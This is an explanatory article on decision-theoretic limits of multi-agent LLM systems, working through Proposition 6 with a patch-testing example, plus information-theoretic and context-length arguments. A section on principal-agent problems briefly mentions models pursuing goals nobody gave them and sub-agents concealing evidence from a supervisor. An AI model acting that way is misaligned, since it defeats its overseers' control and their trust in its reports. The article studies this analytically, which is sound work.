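# Why adding roles to a multi-agent LLM system cannot beat a single Bayes decision maker without new evidence

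## Agent roles, evidence and Bayes decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Many systems divide a task among several copies of an LLM, so that one plans, another carries out the plan, another looks for mistakes, and another settles the final answer. Often all the copies read the same request and documents, and the designers hope that dividing the work will make the answer more reliable. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) uses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to compare such a system with a single ideal decision maker who has the same evidence. The comparison relies on a few precisely defined terms, all of which can be illustrated with numbers in a small example about a software patch.

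### Agents and their roles

An LLM on its own takes in a prompt and produces a reply in one pass. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in several steps, keeping a memory, acting on its surroundings and adjusting to the feedback. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any outside program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs tests. At each step the model works from its context, which *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) defines as the information currently available to it from its input and retained memory.

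Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several LLM instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. Because the contexts are separate, what one agent works out reaches another only through a message or a shared file.

Roles usually come from instructions and do not require different models. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, print the prompts for a chain of three agents that all run on the same model and have no tools. The planner receives the task and must write general guidance without calculating or giving an answer. The solver, often called a worker, receives the task and the plan, and carries out the plan. The reviewer receives the task and the solver's output, looks for logical errors, overlooked cases and inefficiencies, and corrects what it finds. Another of their systems includes a critic, which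 is told to identify flaws in a proposed response.

What a role can find out depends on its tools. In a table of common roles, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the researcher web search and the tester a program for running tests, but lists the planner, the reviewer and the critic as "reasoning only". A role's title doesn't reliably show what tools it has, though. In a system that Anthropic built to write whole applications, a planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. The evaluator could come across a broken button that no document mentioned, an opportunity that a reviewer who only rereads the specification and the code doesn't have.

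The same pattern now appears at large scale. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of one lead and 999 helpers that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents started with the same 60 statements to prove, the definitions behind them and 47 proved lemmas, and they shared notes through a database. Each could also call a proof checker, so they had its results to work with as well as each other's messages.

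### A workflow for judging a patch

A patch is a change to a program, typically meant to repair a fault, but it can itself be faulty. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists several multi-agent LLM systems in which a critic or verifier helps decide whether to trust a patch.

Suppose a team of four agents must decide whether a patch is faulty or sound. All four read the same file, which contains the request for a verdict, a note on how often such patches are faulty and how often the tests err, and a log of three test results.

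| Stage | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The shared file | Steps to follow: count passes and failures, weigh them by the tests' reliability, compare the odds |
| Worker | The shared file and the plan | A draft verdict with reasons |
| Critic | The shared file and the draft | Objections, for instance to a miscount |
| Reviewer | The shared file, the draft and the objections | The final verdict |

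This is a delegated network, a set of agent stages that pass messages forward, without loops, until one stage takes the final action. Systems that run for several rounds also fit if each round counts as a new set of stages. Chun and Ahmed ran three agents for up to three rounds, which makes at most nine stages in a row.

The shared file deliberately omits the patch's code, because someone with unlimited time and perfect logic might be able to determine from the code alone whether the patch works, which would make the tests unnecessary. Even perfect reasoning from the log alone leaves some doubt.

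### Target, signal, prior and posterior

The target is the unknown fact on which the right action depends. Write it $Y$. Here $Y$ has two possible values, faulty and sound.

A signal is an observation whose probabilities can depend on the value of the target. A failing test is a signal about the patch because faulty patches fail tests more often than sound ones. An exogenous signal is one that enters the system from outside, such as a document, a database reply or a measurement. The three results in the log make up the exogenous signal $B = (T_1, T_2, T_3)$. The critic's objections are not exogenous because the critic composed them from what was already in the file. The patch team is in what Ao and colleagues call the "common-evidence regime", where every stage acts on the same underlying signal and none receives anything new from outside.

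We write $H$ for the information a decision maker has when choosing, whether that is the full log, part of the log or somebody's summary. We write $h$ for a particular value of $H$, such as "fail, fail, pass".

The prior is the probability of each value of the target before the signal arrives, $P(Y=y)$. Half of the patches of this kind are faulty, so the prior is 1/2 for each value. The posterior is the probability after the signal, written $\pi_h(y) = P(Y=y \mid H=h)$. Bayes' rule gives it:

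$$\pi_h(y) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(H=h \mid Y=y)}{\sum_{y'} P(Y=y')\,P(H=h \mid Y=y')}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each value by the probability that this value would have produced the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Each test in the example fails a faulty patch with probability 0.8 and passes a sound patch with the same probability. The tests are independent given the patch's true condition, so once that condition is known, a mistake by one test does not change the probability of a mistake by another. While the condition is unknown, the results are correlated. One failure raises the chance that the next test also fails from 0.5 to 0.68, because it makes a faulty patch more probable.

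A faulty patch fails all three tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and a sound patch does so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The equal priors cancel, so after three failures the posterior for "faulty" is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 0.985. If two tests fail and one passes, the probabilities for any given order of results are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a faulty patch and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a sound one, and the posterior is 0.128 / 0.160 = 0.8. A single failing test would give the same posterior, because the pass exactly cancels one of the two failures.

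### Loss, decision rules and Bayes risk

Choosing an action requires a loss function as well as a posterior. The loss $\ell(a, y)$ measures how bad it is to take action $a$ when the target is $y$. In the patch example, a wrong verdict has loss 1 and a right verdict has loss 0, so the expected loss is the probability of error.

A decision rule $\delta$ assigns an action $\delta(h)$ to every value $h$ that the information could take, and it is fixed before anyone looks at the log. For example, the rule "believe the first test and ignore the others" errs with probability 0.2. The rule "call the patch sound only if all three tests pass" errs with probability 0.248, mostly by rejecting sound patches. The rule "go with the majority" errs only when at least two of the three tests are wrong, which happens with probability 0.104.

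The Bayes risk $V(H)$ is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule can reach from the information $H$:

$$V(H) = \inf_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\delta(H), Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a} \sum_{y} \pi_H(y)\,\ell(a,y)\Big]$$

The symbol inf means the greatest lower bound, which here is the minimum, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over both uncertain quantities, the log and the patch. The two expressions are equal because a rule can assign an action to each possible log separately. The best rule therefore assigns each log the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior given that log. If every error has a loss of 1, that action is to name the more probable condition, and the remaining risk is the probability of the other condition.

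| Test results | Probability of this log | Posterior for "faulty" | Best verdict | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fail | 0.26 | 0.985 | Faulty | 0.015 |
| 2 fail, 1 pass | 0.24 | 0.8 | Faulty | 0.2 |
| 1 fail, 2 pass | 0.24 | 0.2 | Sound | 0.2 |
| 3 pass | 0.26 | 0.015 | Sound | 0.015 |

Unanimous logs occur 52 percent of the time and contribute 0.008 to the risk, while split logs occur 48 percent of the time and contribute 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096. The Bayes risk of the example is therefore $V(B) = 0.104$, and more than nine tenths of it comes from split logs.

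The Bayes risk $V(B) = 0.104$ is an average over all the logs the source of information can produce. The chance of error is far below 0.104 after three failures and almost twice 0.104 after a split result. With no test results at all, the Bayes risk is 0.5, and with one result it is 0.2. The Bayes risk also depends on the loss. Suppose that accepting a faulty patch has a loss of 5 while rejecting a sound one still has a loss of 1. The posteriors stay the same, but after one failure and two passes, acceptance now has an expected loss of 5 × 0.2 = 1, against 0.8 for rejection. The best policy is then to accept only after three passes, which has an expected loss of 0.264, compared with 0.312 for following the majority. From here on, a wrong verdict in either direction has a loss of 1.

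A Bayes decision maker is an ideal chooser who knows the true probabilities, has unlimited computation and always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. For the patch, that means knowing the probabilities 1/2 and 0.8 and making no arithmetic errors. An LLM is not generally expected to meet this standard, so Ao and colleagues write the risk of an actual planner as $V(H) + e(H)$, where $e(H)$, the excess risk, is the part due to imperfect use of the information. A team that sometimes miscounts failures might be wrong about 150 patches in 1,000, with 104 of those errors counted in $V(B)$ and 46 in the excess risk.

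### Garbling

The agents in the workflow see more than the log, because they also see one another's messages. Decision theory has a term for a message of this kind. A garbling of $H$ is a message made from $H$, possibly with added randomness, that carries nothing further about the target. In symbols,

$$M = \mu(H, \zeta), \qquad \zeta \text{ independent of } Y \text{ given } H,$$

where $\mu$ is the procedure that writes the message and $\zeta$ is the added randomness. The condition on $\zeta$ can also take the form $P(M=m \mid H=h, Y=y) = P(M=m \mid H=h)$. For anyone who already knows the log, the condition of the patch makes no difference to which message will appear.

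Calling a message a garbling of the log implies nothing about its quality. A perfect copy of the log is a garbling. So is the note "two of three failed", which drops the order of the results, and so is "some tests failed", which also drops the counts. A long and insightful critique is a garbling too if its writer had only the log to work from. The result of a fourth test is not, because a faulty patch would make a failure more likely even given the first three results.

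LLMs routinely supply the randomness $\zeta$. Chun and Ahmed ran their three answering agents at a temperature of 0.7, so the model chose its words partly by chance, and gave each agent a different random seed (42, 43 and 44). These random draws can lead two copies of a model to argue very differently about the same log, but they are unrelated to whether the patch works.

If every stage runs on the same model, knowledge from training is common background and belongs in $H$ for all of them. If this patch had appeared only in the critic's training data, the critic's message could carry evidence that the log does not contain, and would then no longer be a garbling of the log. The patch example rules this out because none of the four agents has any information about the patch beyond the shared file.

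Suppose the log shows two failures and one pass. The worker calls the patch faulty in its draft. The critic correctly objects that one test passed and that the tests are wrong a fifth of the time. The reviewer must give a verdict from the log, the draft and the objection. A Bayes decision maker who reads only the log has an error rate of 0.104, and by definition no single rule applied to the log does better. A team seems different from a single rule because it has several contexts, chance variation between its members, and arguments that no member would have produced alone. Can another role that reads the same three results bring the error below 0.104?

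## The case that a central decision maker is never worse

Adding roles cannot bring the team's error rate on patches of this kind below 0.104 as long as every role works from the same log. Ao and colleagues prove a general version in Proposition 6 of their paper, which states that if no stage of a delegated network receives new information from outside, the network's expected loss is at least as high as that of one Bayes decision maker with the same information. The idea comes from team decision theory, which Roy Radner developed in 1962 for groups whose members share a payoff but hold different information.

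The theorem is in the first version of the paper, dated March 31, 2026. A revision dated October 31, 2026 replaces it with models in which specialists send short reports and a coordinator can go back to the source records. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) discusses Proposition 6 by number, so that reply concerns the first version. The revision doesn't affect the theorem's validity, which a reader can check directly because the proof is only a few lines long.

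### The parts of the network

Ao and colleagues represent a delegated network as a directed acyclic (loop-free) graph whose nodes are stages and whose arrows are messages. Each node has a decision rule that maps the information available at that stage to a message for later stages or, at the last node, to the action.

| Part of the model | In an LLM system | In the patch team |
|---|---|---|
| Node | One call to a model, with its instructions | Planner, worker, critic or reviewer |
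| Common signal $B$ | The request and documents that every agent reads | The shared file with three test results |
| Private signal $Z_i$ | A tool's reply that only agent $i$ receives | None |
| Message $M_i$ | A plan, draft, critique or summary | The plan, the draft verdict, the objections |
| Internal randomness $R_i$ | The chance element in the model's choice of words | The same |
| Final action $A$ | The answer, or a command that the system carries out | "Faulty" or "sound" |

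The proof holds whatever decision rule each node uses. One node could be a large model with a carefully written prompt, and another could be three lines of code that count failures.

Let $E = (B, Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ denote all the exogenous signals. The central decision maker in the theorem sees all of $E$, including any private signals. The patch team has no private signals, so its $E$ is just $B$.

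### The proof

Because the graph has no loops, we can list the stages in an order in which every message comes from an earlier stage. The first stage writes $M_1 = f_1(B, Z_1, R_1)$, which depends only on outside signals and chance. The next stage may also read $M_1$, but if we substitute the formula for $M_1$, its message too depends only on outside signals and chance. Repeating the substitution up to the last stage gives

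$$A = F(E, R),$$

where $R$ collects the random draws of all the stages. The plan, the draft and the critique are intermediate steps in computing $F$, and none of them appears in the final formula.

The proof assumes that $R$ is independent of the target $Y$ given $E$. Once $E$ is known, the network is therefore equally likely to take a given action whatever the target's value:

$$P(A=a \mid E=e, Y=y) = P(A=a \mid E=e) = q(a \mid e).$$

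Now fix one value $e$ of the evidence. Let $L(a,e) = \sum_y \pi_e(y)\,\ell(a,y)$ be the expected loss of action $a$ under the posterior. The action and the target are independent given $e$, so the network's expected loss at $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y) \mid E=e] = \sum_a \sum_y q(a \mid e)\,\pi_e(y)\,\ell(a,y) = \sum_a q(a \mid e)\,L(a,e) \;\ge\; \min_a L(a,e).$$

The inequality holds because the weights $q(a \mid e)$ add up to one, and a weighted average can't be smaller than the smallest number that goes into it. Averaging both sides over all values of the evidence gives Proposition 6:

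$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min_a L(a,E)\big] = V(E).$$

With common evidence, $E = B$ and the lower limit is $V(B)$.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026), published two months before Ao and colleagues' paper, also gives a proof, with almost no algebra. It considers a centre that reads the outputs of all the agents in the first layer of a system. The centre could privately simulate the rest of the network, including its random draws, and give the same answer. The network's method is therefore one of the methods available to the centre, so the centre's best method can't be worse. Liu, Kong and Pei call the result a "sanity check". They focus on the constraints, chiefly limited context, that keep all the material from reaching one place and so give a hierarchy of agents a purpose.

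### The patch team again

Among 100 patches whose log shows two failures and one pass, about 80 are faulty and 20 are sound. The critic objects that one test passed and that the tests are wrong a fifth of the time. It writes this objection from the log, which is the same for all 100 patches, so the objection is no more likely for a sound patch than for a faulty one. If it persuades the reviewer to change "faulty" to "sound" in 10 cases, about 8 of those patches will be faulty and 2 will be sound, so the change corrects about 2 verdicts and makes about 8 wrong.

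The same reasoning covers everything the team could do. Let $s$ be the share of split logs on which the reviewer goes against the majority of the tests, and $u$ the share of unanimous logs on which the reviewer does so. The team's error rate is then

$$0.104 + 0.288\,s + 0.504\,u.$$

Each coefficient is the probability of that kind of log multiplied by the difference between the two verdicts' chances of error, which is 0.48 × 0.6 for split logs and 0.52 × 0.97 for unanimous ones. Neither $s$ nor $u$ can be negative, so the total can't fall below 0.104. A team that is wrong about 150 patches in 1,000 might side with the odd test out on about one split log in six and follow the majority on every other log.

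A network does as well as the central decision maker if every action it takes is a best action given the evidence. The patch team meets this condition when its reviewer always follows the majority, whether four agents reach the verdict through a long exchange or a line of code counts the failures. Choosing at random between equally good actions does no harm. If the log held only one failure and one pass, the posterior would be 1/2 and the reviewer could toss a coin without raising the error rate.

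The limit applies to average performance. The team may well be right on a particular patch where the Bayes decision maker is wrong, because the odd test out is correct in one of every five split logs. But nobody can tell from a split log whether it is one of those. A few cases in which a critic corrected a bad verdict are therefore not evidence against the theorem unless someone has also counted the good verdicts that the critic overturned.

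### The same conclusion from information theory

Anchan and Sen set Proposition 6 beside a second sceptical argument, which starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result about how much information can survive a series of steps. The argument treats the path from the target to the final agent as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it:

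$$Y \to E \to M.$$

Here $M$ is whatever the final agent receives from the others. Mutual information, $I(Y;M)$, is the average amount by which learning $M$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. The data processing inequality is

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;E).$$

To see why it holds, split the information that $E$ and $M$ jointly carry about $Y$ in two ways:

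$$I(Y;E) + I(Y;M \mid E) \;=\; I(Y;M) + I(Y;E \mid M).$$

The term $I(Y;M \mid E)$ is the information the message adds about $Y$ when the evidence is already known. It is zero because the message is a garbling of the evidence. The term $I(Y;E \mid M)$ is the information the evidence adds when only the message is known. It can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

However, a system with more bits of information doesn't always make fewer errors. In the patch example, the full log carries about 0.59 bits about the patch's condition, while a message that reports only whether most of the tests failed carries about 0.52 bits. Readers of either one have the same error rate, 0.104, because the detail missing from the message would never have changed the verdict.

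The argument therefore also needs an induced estimator. An estimator is a rule that turns what an agent has received into a guess about the target. Suppose the final agent in the network guesses $g(M)$, where $M = \mu(E, \zeta)$ is the message that the other agents produce from the evidence $E$ and their random draws $\zeta$. A single agent who holds $E$ can make the same draws, compute $M$ and apply $g$. Its rule, $g(\mu(E,\zeta))$, is the estimator that the network induces. It makes each guess as often as the network does in the same circumstances, so it has the same error rate. The lowest error rate that the single agent can reach from $E$ is therefore no higher than the lowest that anyone can reach from $M$.

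This last step repeats the simulation argument, which proves the ranking of error rates without mutual information. The information-theoretic part adds a measure of how much information a message leaves out.

Proponents apply this argument to systems with equal budgets of reasoning tokens, the fragments of text a model produces while working on an answer, but neither inequality includes a token count. Extending the argument from ideal estimators to actual models requires a further premise, which Anchan and Sen identify as "perfect context utilization". A single agent must use a long context as effectively as a short one.

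### Random draws that carry evidence

The proof requires only that the agents' random draws be independent of the target given $E$. The draws may depend on one another, so the theorem covers both ten independent copies of a model and ten copies that all misread the same line of the log.

The condition needs the words "given $E$". Liu, Kong and Pei require only that the randomness be independent of the target, which is slightly too weak. Suppose someone who knows the patch's true condition has added a coded note to the file. They tossed a fair coin and recorded the truth on heads and the opposite on tails. Neither the note nor the coin alone gives any information about the patch. But if the critic has access to the result of the toss, it can decode the note and the team will never be wrong. The toss is independent of the target, but not given the note, so it should be counted among the exogenous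 signals.

Knowledge in a model's weights raises the same issue on a larger scale. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, treat each model's training data as a private signal and use David Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information to show that voting and debate can't beat a central decision maker who has all the signals. The limit therefore holds for a team of different models, but the central decision maker must have learned from the training data of every model in the team. A developer choosing between the team and one of its members doesn't have such a decision maker as an option.

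### Rounds and loops

The proof requires the absence of loops only for the substitution. The substitution also works for repeated rounds, because each round counts as a new set of stages. The agents may also decide when to stop, since that decision depends only on the evidence and the random draws. They must eventually stop, because otherwise there is no action to evaluate.

*A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) studies agents on a graph that keep exchanging information while new data arrive. At any moment, an agent minimizes its probability of error by picking the most probable hypothesis given all the raw data that could have reached it by then, and no scheme for passing on and combining beliefs does better. Those data may be much less than all the data on the graph, so a central decision maker with all of it can do better still. Repeated communication lets an agent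 catch up with evidence held elsewhere, but it can't make the agent more accurate than the best decision based on that evidence.

### Evidence that the agents go looking for

In the proof, $E$ is the same for the network and for the centre, and nothing that the agents do affects what arrives. Many real agents choose what to search for or which test to run. Suppose the critic may order two more tests whenever the log is split. The team's error rate then falls from 0.104 to about 0.058. (One more test wouldn't help. It could at best turn a split of two to one into a tie.)

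The theorem still holds for the enlarged evidence, because 0.058 is the Bayes risk once the extra results are included. A fair comparison now requires a single decision maker who can order the same tests. That decision maker would order them for the same logs and also reach 0.058. The simulation argument extends to this case, because a central decision maker who can ask every question available to the network can copy how the network chooses its questions. If the single agent has only the original three results, the comparison measures the value of the two extra tests, even though the gain is attributed to the critic.

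Agents can also change the thing they are judging. In the model, the target is fixed, but a worker that repairs a patch can change whether it is faulty. We can usually restate such a task to fit the model by treating the repaired patch as the action and the unknown facts about what the program has to do as the target.

### Costs outside the loss function

The loss $\ell(a,y)$ depends only on the action and the target. It doesn't account for how long the decision took, what it cost, who saw the documents or who is accountable for the outcome, and any of these can be a good reason to use several agents.

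Time is the simplest case. Suppose each minute of delay adds 0.01 to the loss, and a team can divide a long file and finish in 3 minutes while a single reader needs 10. If both have an error rate of 0.104, the team's total loss is 0.134 and the single reader's is 0.204. Proposition 6 leaves out this advantage in speed, which the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours also had.

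Privacy can be a reason to avoid a central decision maker. A hospital might let one agent read patient files and pass on only a yes or a no. The theorem's central decision maker would read all the files, which is what the hospital wants to prevent. Accountability can also justify separate roles. A company may insist that whoever writes a change cannot also approve it, so that a second party answers for the decision, and it may keep that rule even if the second party rarely finds a problem.

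The theorem no longer holds in general if the loss function also accounts for speed and who saw the files. The simulation argument works because the centre can copy the network's action. But the centre can't in general match the network's speed or restrict the files to the one agent that saw them, so its loss may be higher.

### Agents with goals of their own

Economists study delegation as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that LLM systems with a supervisor and sub-agents fit this description. A supervisor usually can't see a sub-agent's full context or reasoning, and the paper cites experiments in which models pursued goals nobody had given them. It uses the economists'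 term "agency loss" for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one the system produces.

Conflict between agents, such as a critic rewarded for finding fault with a worker's output, may well make the team more careful and so reduce its excess risk, but it can't bring the expected loss below $V(E)$. The proof allows arbitrary decision rules in the network, so the agents' objectives affect the result only through the probabilities $q(a \mid e)$ with which the network takes each action.

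Suppose the critic is biased towards accepting patches and can persuade the team to accept any patch that passes at least one test. The team then rejects a patch only when all three tests fail. It accepts 48.8 percent of faulty patches and rejects 0.8 percent of sound ones, for an average error rate of 0.248. An honest team could reach 0.104, so the agency loss is 0.144. Better incentives could eliminate this loss but could not lower the error rate below 0.104. Zhang and colleagues find the same for voting and debate, where their limit holds for any protocol and any pattern of behaviour the agents settle into.

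The limit depends on whose loss function we use. A decision maker that minimises the owner's losses might do badly under the critic's loss function, and a network that gives the critic some influence might do better. Proposition 6 applies to each loss function separately, and each has a different best rule.

Concealing evidence is worse than having a bias that everyone can see, because the reviewer then decides from less than $E$. The central decision maker in the theorem sees all of $E$, including anything a sub-agent would hide, but an actual supervisor rarely does. Proposition 6 therefore doesn't justify a supervisor dismissing its sub-agents and deciding alone, since without them it may not have the evidence.

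### A centre with unlimited capacity

The theorem compares a network with an ideal decision maker, but a developer normally has to choose between a network and a single LLM. When both have the same evidence, each has some excess risk above $V(B)$. Proposition 6 implies that neither excess can be negative, but it doesn't determine which is larger. If the limit is an error rate of 10.4 percent, for example, a team can still do better than a single model by erring on 12 percent of patches when the model errs on 15 percent.

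For some tasks the limit has no practical consequence. If the answer follows from the evidence by logic alone, as when agents must decide whether a given proof is valid, an ideal reasoner never errs and $V(B)$ is zero. The theorem then implies only that error rates aren't negative. Every error a real system makes on such a task is excess risk, which a second agent could in principle remove.

Anchan and Sen attribute the difference to the centre's capacity, which Ao and colleagues leave unlimited. In Anchan and Sen's model, a task is a chain of steps. One agent can carry out the whole chain, or a series of fresh agents can each do part of it and pass a summary to the next (a handoff). The probability that a step fails may rise with the amount of text in the agent's context. If it doesn't rise, the single agent does at least as well as any division of the work, however long the chain is, because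 a fresh agent gains nothing from its shorter context and every handoff risks losing information. They assume without proof that a summary is never better than the full record, apart from the advantage of being shorter.

One of their examples is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. If the agent were as accurate on the hundredth transaction as on the first, it should be able to handle a ledger of any length alone. This version of the argument applies to fallible agents as well as ideal ones, but only without context degradation, which is the fall in a model's accuracy as the text it must attend to grows longer or noisier.

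## The case for dividing work among limited models

Real models lose accuracy as their contexts fill up, and they have other limits that the theorem's central decision maker does not have. Supporters of multi-agent systems can therefore accept the full proof and still prefer a team of agents.

### Lowering excess risk while the Bayes risk stays fixed

In the October revision of their paper, Ao and colleagues allow for this reply by splitting a real planner's risk into $V(H)$ and $e(H)$. More careful work on the same evidence can lower only the excess risk $e(H)$. In their running example, a service centre has regular capacity for eleven of its twelve appointments. Without opening another record, a critic can count the assignments in a draft schedule and notice that they exceed capacity. The objection is a garbling of the evidence the planner already had, but it helps if the planner never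 did the count. Finding an outside provider for the twelfth appointment requires a new record, which can lower $V(H)$.

When a team and a single model act on the same $H$, their risks can differ only in excess risk. If the single model is wrong about 150 patches in 1,000 and the team about 120, the team has reduced the excess from 46 errors to 16, and no set of roles could remove more than 46. A better single model has less excess risk for roles to remove, and one that matches the Bayes decision maker has none.

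Often the last agent in a team doesn't see $H$ at all, only a message $M$ from the others. Write $e_1$ for the single model's excess risk and $e_2$ for that of the last agent. The team then has the lower risk if

$$V(M) - V(H) \;<\; e_1(H) - e_2(M).$$

The left side is the communication loss, and the right side is the fall in excess risk. If a worker on the patch team passes on the number of failed tests, $V(M)$ is still 0.104, so there is no communication loss and any fall in excess risk is a net gain. If the worker passes on only the first test result, $V(M)$ is 0.2. The reviewer's risk is then at least 0.2, which is higher than the single model's 0.15, however well the reviewer reasons.

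### Long contexts and mistaken beliefs

The best-documented source of excess risk is context degradation. Anchan and Sen review about half a dozen studies of it. Modarressi and colleagues found that eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of text as with a short text, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7. Du and colleagues found that accuracy falls with length even when the model has located the relevant passage. Hong and colleagues saw declines across eighteen models, though the declines varied by task.

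In Anchan and Sen's own pilot, the effect of longer input depended on what counted as a failure. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, the same 100 arithmetic problems behind increasing amounts of irrelevant prose, up to about 63,000 tokens. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5 and 6 percent at every length. But the instructions also asked for a final line in a fixed format, and the share of replies without that line rose from zero to 25.5 percent. In 47 of those 51 replies, the number was still right. A fresh agent with the instruction near the question might avoid this failure, but repeating the instruction next to the question might work as well without a second agent.

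Mistaken beliefs are another source of excess risk. Suppose a model assumes that one patch in ten is faulty, although the note in the file gives the rate as one half. After two failures and one pass, its posterior for "faulty" is 0.31 instead of 0.8, so it accepts the patch. It rejects only after three failures, which gives an error rate of 0.248 and an excess risk of 0.144. A critic that checks the assumption against the note could remove all of that excess, because $H$ already contained the correct rate. A second copy of the model that also ignores the note would repeat the error.

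### Limited computation and usable information

Dividing work helps most clearly when each agent can process only a limited amount at once. Suppose an agent can read only two items, so it sees two of the three test results in the log. It has to guess when they disagree, and its error rate is 0.2. Two such agents can do better in a chain. The first reads two results and writes down how many failed. The second reads that number and the third result, and can then work out the majority. The pair's error rate is 0.104, the lowest possible. Neither agent could have reached that rate alone, and the pair received no new evidence from outside.

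The first agent's note can't contain more information about the patch than the log does, yet the second agent gets more out of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure for this. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of prediction rules that an agent is able to carry out. The usable information in $H$ about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(H \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid \varnothing)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid H)\big],$$

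where $f(Y \mid H)$ is the probability that the rule gives to the true value after reading $H$, and $f(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the probability it gives without reading anything. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller family the data processing inequality can fail, and computation can increase the usable information.

In the example, a two-item agent can use 0.46 bits of the raw log. After the first agent replaces two results with their count, the second can use 0.59 bits, which is everything the log contains. Encryption is an extreme case of the same effect, since an encrypted text may be recoverable in principle but useless to any practical reader until someone decrypts it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) extended the measure to single examples and used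 it to compare how hard datasets are for particular models.

This answers the information-theoretic argument for a single agent, but it doesn't show that a second agent is necessary. A single two-item agent also reaches 0.104 if it can write itself a note and take a second turn, so the gain comes from the intermediate note, regardless of which agent writes it.

### Radner's processors

Radner's 1962 team theory assumed that people had different information but no limits on computation. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), he argued that organisations spread processing over many people because each person needs time to process each item. In the basic model, a processor can add one number to a running total per unit of time. One processor needs 40 units to add 40 numbers. Eight processors can each add five numbers in 5 units and then combine their subtotals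 in pairs over three rounds, finishing in 8 units.

The eight processors do 47 additions instead of 40 because they also have to add up subtotals. They reach the same total as the single processor, so with enough time the team is no more accurate. But if a decision is due after 10 units, the single processor has added only ten numbers and has to estimate the rest. Adding more processors soon saves little time. Forty processors would need 7 units, compared with 8 units for eight processors, because most of the time would go into combining subtotals.

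*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for idealised versions of the transformer, the neural network behind current LLMs. It splits a long input among $w$ agents and counts both the total number of steps and the depth, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. A single agent can always simulate the team with the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor, by doing each agent's steps in turn. The team's possible advantages are a smaller depth and shorter inputs for each agent.

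Adding agents reduces the depth for some tasks but not others. Suppose four agents must determine whether the string 11100100 contains an odd number of ones, and each holds two digits. Each agent works out the answer for its own pair, and the agents then merge their answers two at a time. For $N$ digits and $w$ agents, the depth is on the order of $N/w + \log w$, the same pattern as in Radner's sums. But finding "the friend of b's boss" takes two lookups, and the second can't start until the first has returned a name, so adding agents doesn't shorten the chain, even though together they can hold more facts.

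### The cost of a long context and the cost of a handoff

Anchan and Sen assume in their chain model that a task of $L$ steps succeeds only if every step does. A step fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$, where $c$ is the number of tokens in the agent's context. They work with the logarithmic loss

$$g(c) = -\ln\big(1 - \varepsilon(c)\big),$$

because these losses add up along the chain. If the total is $G$, the chance that the whole task succeeds is $e^{-G}$.

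A single agent starts with a task statement of $c_0$ tokens and adds $k$ tokens at each step, so at step $t$ its context holds $c_0 + kt$. A fresh agent that takes over with a summary of $s$ tokens has only $c_0 + s + k$ on its first step. Each handoff also has a cost $h$, the part of the summary's effect on failures that context length doesn't explain. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, division wins when

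$$\sum_{t=2}^{L} \big[\,g(c_0 + kt) - g(c_0 + s + k)\,\big] \;>\; (L-1)\,h.$$

The left side is the loss that fresh agents avoid by working in short contexts, and the right side is the loss that handoffs add. Each handoff adds the same loss, but the loss avoided per step grows as the single agent's context fills up. If the failure curve rises far enough, the left side exceeds the right beyond some length.

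For the ledger example, Anchan and Sen assume $c_0 = 1{,}000$, $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $h = 0.02$ and a straight line, $g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005\,c$. They chose these values as plausible and did not measure them. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rises from about 1 percent at the start to 5 percent at the 22nd transaction and 19 percent at the hundredth. With a slope $\lambda$, the condition simplifies to

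$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k} = \frac{2\,(0.02 + 0.0015)}{0.002} = 21.5.$$

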